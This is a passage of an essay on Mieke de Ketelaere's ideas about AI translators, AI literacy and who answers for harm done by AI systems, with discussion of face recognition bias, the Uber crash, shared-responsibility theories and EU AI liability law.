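Training could remedy the officers' lack of preparation, and some now exists. De Ketelaere discussed an AI translator course in Belgium on a podcast by the data company Sama, according to its *Building Responsible AI with Mieke de Ketelaere* (2022). Six Dutch universities of applied sciences, including Rotterdam, The Hague, Fontys and Avans, have gone further and jointly developed a master's degree called AI Translator. None of their descriptions of the programme mentions De Ketelaere or her book, so the shared name does not prove that they took the idea from her.

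Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences' *New Master's programme AI Translator accredited* (2026) lists three professional roles. A strategist designs an organisation's plans for AI, an advisor recommends responsible and effective applications, and a change agent guides their introduction. Graduates might talk to a privacy expert, a personnel adviser, someone from the shop floor, or patients and customers. The Rotterdam role is wider than McKinsey's and close to De Ketelaere's, except that the graduate still works for an organisation.

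The Hague University of Applied Sciences (THUAS, 2026) describes the translator as someone who is not a technical specialist and may advise against AI. It adds that a clever use of Excel is sometimes enough. The police officers had reached the same conclusion but didn't tell their managers.

Fontys and Avans offer the programme as a joint degree, in English in Eindhoven and in Dutch in Den Bosch. It takes one year full-time or two years part-time. Fontys' *Master AI-Translator* says that applicants need not be programmers, but that they will gain "technical confidence" by working with AI themselves. They will also study ethics, law, communication and change management. No one has graduated yet, so it is impossible to judge whether a year of this is enough to prepare someone to question an engineer's answer.

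The first students were due to start in September 2026. At Fontys, this depended on enough students enrolling, which the university promised to confirm by 1 July. Fontys is now recruiting part-time students for February 2027 and further students for September 2027, and one of its lecturers wrote about looking forward to joining the programme "this September". The programme evidently still exists, but neither the recruitment nor the lecturer's comment confirms that the first class began on time.

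### AI literacy instead?

A company could also try to manage without a translator by teaching everyone the basics of AI. De Ketelaere wants both translators and this wider teaching, so that the burden of explaining AI does not fall on one person. She told Altair that people use a microwave safely without knowing the physics, because they know what they can put in it and for how long, and she wants many teams to understand AI at this level.

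The microwave comparison makes AI literacy sound easier than it is. The rules for using a microwave hardly change, and anyone who puts a metal fork in one sees the mistake immediately. Amazon's software produced unfair scores that looked as orderly as fair ones. A user would have needed to know what to check, and the checks would be different for a news feed or a crime map.

European law has pushed companies towards general AI literacy. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally required developers and deployers to do what they could to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, taking into account the staff's training and the people affected by the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening this so that the Commission and member states would only encourage companies to promote literacy. Neither version requires a company to appoint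 a translator, and a short course for all staff does not make it anyone's job to talk to people outside the company.

But literacy lets people check the translator, which a translator cannot do for them. To discover what had happened, the police managers only needed to know enough to ask whether the advice on the slide came from the system, which doesn't require understanding logistic regression.

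### Or a chatbot?

Chatbots can now do much of the plain explaining that De Ketelaere wanted from translators, which they were less able to do when she wrote the book. A manager can give one a technical report, ask what overfitting means for next year's sales forecast, and keep asking questions without embarrassment. With access to a system's code and data, a current model can also examine the system itself. It could probably have written the missing tool for the police in minutes, if the data scientists had allowed it.

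But a chatbot mostly helps people who ask it questions, and the police managers looked at their phones even with human experts in the room. A chatbot that answers a manager's questions about a CV tool will not normally seek out the applicants or notice that a lawyer in the meeting has stopped talking. It can also give a fluent but wrong explanation, which leaves a manager who relies on it in much the same position as the police managers with their single slide.

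A chatbot and some basic training may well be enough for a company with one simple system and a manager willing to learn. The case for a human translator is stronger when a system affects people who aren't part of the discussions about it, or when departments distrust each other. Such a translator would spend less time explaining algorithms than De Ketelaere imagined in 2021, and more time finding out what people want from a system and telling managers things they would rather not hear.

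## Who should answer for what an AI system does?

De Ketelaere writes that when something goes wrong with an AI system, "we should not blame the engineers alone". They are one part of a complex whole and cannot foresee every situation their systems will meet. She doesn't excuse them, but in her account managers carry the final responsibility, even though few of them understand the systems. She also told MultiMinds that everyone must understand at least roughly what AI is, because people can't decide together what they will and won't allow until they do. Her broadest statement came on *Reimagine Marketing*, a podcast by her former employer, SAS, where she said responsibility should lie "with all people involved in the AI".

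This position joins three claims:

- Several parties may be to blame after an AI system does harm.
- Several parties have duties before it does any.
- Everyone should have a part in setting the rules.

Having a say in how an AI system is used, having a duty to test it and being to blame when it fails each need a separate argument. Someone who has never heard of machine learning can have a say in whether the police may use face recognition, but is hardly to blame when it identifies the wrong person. An engineer may have a duty to test a system and still be blameless if it fails in a way that no reasonable test would have caught.

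De Ketelaere is most convincing about the rules. On the SAS podcast she described how an image search for "CEO" used to show only men. If Google corrects this, it has to decide whether women should make up 30% of the pictures, which she gave as their share of actual CEOs, or 50%, their share of the population. Engineers can build either version, but they aren't trained to judge which is fair, and people in Belgium and India may disagree. She wants a team from several disciplines to settle such questions before anyone builds the system. In *Waarom de computer beter niet beslist* ("Why the computer had better not decide"), Mazijn and Ginis make the related complaint that organisations introduce many algorithms to avoid complicated discussions.

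However, a team inside Google is not the public. De Ketelaere wants every citizen to learn about AI, but this is easier to defend as a right than as a duty. A job applicant who has never thought about AI should still be able to object to an unfair score.

### Face recognition in the wrong place

De Ketelaere gave MultiMinds her example of the face recognition model, trained in the West and used in Asia, to show that the algorithm is not always at fault. She attributed the model's errors to what the business side had failed to tell the data scientist.

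The technical part of this is right. A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if their numbers are close enough. It learns from its training pictures which differences between faces matter. If few of those pictures show Asian faces, the model will be worse at telling Asian faces apart and will more often match two different people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces.

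But the NIST results also weaken the data scientist's excuse. Millions of people of Asian descent live in Western countries, so the model would have made the same errors there. A data scientist who compared error rates between groups could have found the problem without knowing about the company's plans for Asia.

Who is to blame depends on what the parties told each other. If the data scientist asked where the company would use the model and heard "only in Europe", the business side is mainly at fault for the launch in Asia. If the documentation warned about Asian faces and a manager launched it anyway, the manager is. If a software firm advertised the model as working on any face, the firm is. And if nobody asked and nobody told, both sides failed. Their duties might look like this:

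| Party | Before launch | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model on different groups; state where the data came from and where not to use the model | Explain why the tests missed the problem, or why it supplied the model despite them |
| Deployer | Tell the developer where it will use the model; try it on local people; decide whether to launch | Explain why it launched and how quickly it stopped |
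| Translator | Check that both sides have exchanged this information; report any gaps to management | Show which warnings they passed on, and to whom |

De Ketelaere's leniency toward the developer is mostly justified when the developer is an individual employee, since a data scientist rarely decides where the company uses or sells a product. In her example, the data scientist and "the business" also seem to belong to the same company, so blaming the business still leaves the company answerable for what it built. Her verdict is too lenient when the developer is a separate firm that knows far more about the model than its customers do. Such a firm should not wait for each customer to mention that some of the people the camera films will be Asian.

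De Ketelaere does ask a good deal of engineers elsewhere. She proposed an oath for them, modelled on the Hippocratic Oath, which would include a promise to make systems as transparent and explainable as possible. It would be weaker than the Hippocratic Oath, because doctors who seriously break the rules of their profession can lose their licence to practise, and data scientists have no such licence. In *Challenging AI with Geertrui Mieke de Ketelaere*, a 2024 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, she also questioned whether developers should publish every model for anyone to download, because some users will have different moral standards. She would keep certain models behind an interface that the developer controls.

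### Medicine leaflets and model cards

A developer that knows a system's weaknesses should tell the people who use it, and De Ketelaere has spent years looking for a good way to do this. In December 2020, she and her imec colleague Axel Nackaerts called in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd for an energy label for AI. She then compared the warning she wanted on news feeds to warnings about long-term use of a medicine. By 2024, she was asking for something like the leaflet in a medicine box.

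The nearest existing thing is the model card, a developer's published description of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and what its known weaknesses are. De Ketelaere thinks writing one is a good exercise for engineers, because they have to think about their data and their original aim. But she told Pondering AI that large companies list everything that could go wrong so that they can answer any complaint with "sorry, it was in the model card". When she asks audiences, almost everyone says they have used ChatGPT, but no one says they have read its model card. She thinks most people would get nothing out of reading it anyway.

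She says a leaflet tells patients how to notice that something is wrong and what to do then, without requiring them to understand the chemistry. For a chatbot, that might mean a page on the kinds of question it often gets wrong, how to check an answer and where to report a harmful one.

This would be an improvement, but the comparison overrates medicine leaflets, which also list rare side effects at length and which many patients throw away unread. Patients get more protection from the regulator, which examines the trials before the medicine goes on sale, and from the doctor or pharmacist, who has usually considered whether it suits them. De Ketelaere is aware of this and points out that the makers of medicines, cars and food test and document their products before launch. She complains that ChatGPT arrived without documentation its users could understand.

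She is also a little unfair to model cards, because a long technical document can protect people who never read it, as long as researchers, journalists or a regulator do. Developers should therefore publish a short leaflet as well as the card, and neither document should free them from liability for a defect they could have fixed.

### Layers and many hands

A good leaflet still wouldn't tell an injured person which part of the system had failed. De Ketelaere told Pondering AI that, strictly speaking, the AI is only an algorithm that calculates a number. Some engineers put guardrails around it, and others add the software that turns the number into an automatic decision. She calls these "onion layers" and compares the product to a Russian doll, which people buy for its colours without knowing what is inside. When the product fails, people say the AI isn't working, but the error may be in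 one of the layers.

Suppose a model compares two faces from a camera at an office door and gives them a similarity score of 0.83. One engineer trained the model, a second chose 0.80 as the threshold for a match, and a third wrote the rule that opens the door after a match. If the door opens for a stranger, the model may have worked as its developer described, but the threshold may have been too low for an office with 5,000 employees. With chatbots, different companies often handle these steps. One trains the model, another adds instructions and filters, and a shop puts the result on its website.

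De Ketelaere uses the layers to criticise a lack of transparency, but they also support an objection to her position. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this to computing in 1996 and added other reasons why nobody answers for software. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. If responsibility lies with everybody involved, each of them can blame the others, and companies with good lawyers will be the most successful at this.

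Thompson still wanted to hold officials personally responsible for what they had contributed, including what they had failed to prevent. That is possible with the office door if every layer records what it receives and passes on. An investigator could then see that the score was reasonable and ask who had chosen the threshold. De Ketelaere's call for transparency would be stronger if it included such records, because they let people assign blame as well as understand the system.

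### When the person in the middle takes the blame

The human operator sometimes takes the moral and legal blame for what an AI system does, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company that made it.

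De Ketelaere's worried relative asked who is responsible when self-driving cars cause accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software had repeatedly reclassified her as different kinds of object. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving.

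Companies may create the same arrangement with good intentions. On the SAS podcast, Ruben Missinne of the Belgian retailer Colruyt said that AI would never take over the responsibilities of its staff. This is reassuring if employees can overrule the software. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that such a "human in the loop" needs decisions they can understand, knowledge of how the system works, a grasp of the moral and legal issues, and enough time. A person without these can only approve what the machine proposes and take the blame later. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, similarly argues that this person "needs a real job".

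An AI translator would make a convenient scapegoat when a system fails. The translator has spoken to every department and was supposed to notice misunderstandings, so both the engineers and the managers can say that nobody warned them. De Ketelaere insists that managers have final responsibility, which helps because it keeps the decision to launch, and the blame for a bad launch, with someone who had the power to refuse. The translator should also put warnings in writing.

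### Young and Apel on sharing responsibility

Buddeberg, a philosopher at the University of Marburg, offers a way to share responsibility without making it disappear. She distinguishes three meanings of the word. Someone can be liable for what they did, have a duty to take care of something, or owe others a justification of their actions. Debates about AI concentrate on liability and, to some extent, on justification. According to Celina Buyle on the VLAIO podcast, De Ketelaere gives an example of justification in the Dutch edition: when an algorithm refuses people a loan, they want to know why, partly so that they can do something about it.

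Buddeberg draws on the American political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothes made in sweatshops. Young argued that blaming individuals was not enough to end the exploitation, because everyone could excuse themselves by saying that they had not known, that they had worked for somebody else, or that competition had left them powerless. De Ketelaere offers her data scientist the excuse of not knowing. In Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions help to sustain an injustice shares a responsibility to change it, including governments, manufacturers, shoppers and even the exploited workers, though those with more power must do more. This responsibility concerns what people should change in the future and does not affect who is legally guilty.

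The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel started from the fact that people who argue already belong to a community that can demand reasons. Its members are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them, and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. Apel wrote that this shared responsibility "by no means excludes the traditional concept of individually attributable responsibility".

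This answers part of the objection from many hands. Shared responsibility supplements individual liability, so a company cannot escape a claim for damages by saying that society is responsible too. On Apel's view, people who share responsibility must also make sure that somebody assigns specific duties, which usually doesn't happen when many people are involved. De Ketelaere's claims about citizens and public debate fit this view well. Her remark about not blaming engineers alone concerns liability, which still depends on who did what.

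The theory is less helpful on how to make powerful companies take part. Buddeberg admits that many people will follow their own interests, and that a few corporations that develop AI also increasingly control public discussion. She also discusses the workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data, whom De Ketelaere leaves out of her figure of the groups around the translator. Many of them work long hours on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Young would say that even they share the responsibility for changing these conditions, but they can do little without support from people with more money and influence.

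### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties much as the face recognition example suggests. It calls a developer that markets a system under its own name a "provider". For high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and many uses of face recognition, the provider must manage risks, test the system, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider's data must also suit the place where it intends the system to be used. The Act would not cover a system used only in Asia, but a firm that trained a high-risk system on Asian faces and sold it for use in Belgium could not excuse itself just by saying that nobody had told it to include Belgian faces.

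The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, if it becomes dangerous, stop using it and report the problem. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is some protection against the moral crumple zone. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it takes on the provider's duties.

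The Act also requires something like De Ketelaere's leaflet. Providers of high-risk systems must supply clear instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. But these instructions go to the deployer, not to the applicant whose CV the system rejects.

Most of these high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package that would delay them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. *brAInfood*, a timeline published in August 2026 by the Flemish knowledge centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, confirms that the EU has since approved the package and changed several deadlines. The duty to tell people about AI, which covers chatbots and manipulated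 images, among other things, did take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU verplicht melding AI bij bewerkte afbeeldingen en chatbot* (2026). Deployers also have disclosure duties, which Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Tool* explains to organisations that use a chatbot or make texts and images with AI.

The AI Act mostly sets duties that apply before harm occurs. Other laws govern compensation afterwards, above all the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If several manufacturers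 are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, and Nissenbaum had recommended liability without proof of fault for software three decades earlier. The directive also addresses De Ketelaere's complaint about model cards, because under its rules a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe.

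However, the directive has a large gap. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own for a claim. It also concerns manufacturers and sellers much more than organisations that only use a system. A woman rejected by a biased CV tool would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue deployers as well as developers, by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims based on a deployer's carelessness still depend mainly on national law. Buddeberg gives this history in a footnote, but in her main text she describes the directive as adopted in September 2022.

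De Ketelaere has become more critical of EU regulation. On the SAS podcast she said Europe was doing "a fantastic job" with its first steps towards an ethical framework, though it told companies what to do but not how. By 2024 she thought the AI Act had so many exclusions that companies were looking for ways around it. She told Pondering AI that you don't need the Act to take "your own responsibility and liability", and that existing rules such as consumer protection law already cover much of what AI does.

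The delays partly support De Ketelaere's view. A company that uses AI to select staff should check it for bias now, whatever the deadline, and discrimination law already applies to its decisions. But responsibility that a company takes on voluntarily does little for the people the company harms if it later changes its mind. De Ketelaere's favourite comparison is with the car, which became acceptable once society had added seatbelts, driving licences and road signs, but governments made most of those compulsory.

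De Ketelaere also relies on the law in her own campaigning. A Belgian man took his own life after weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot, and in 2023 his family asked her to make the case public. She and three other experts founded the Safe AI Companion Collective, which filed complaints against the chatbot's developer, Chai Research, with the Belgian data protection authority and the federal economy ministry. She has since asked the European Commission for stricter rules on chatbots.
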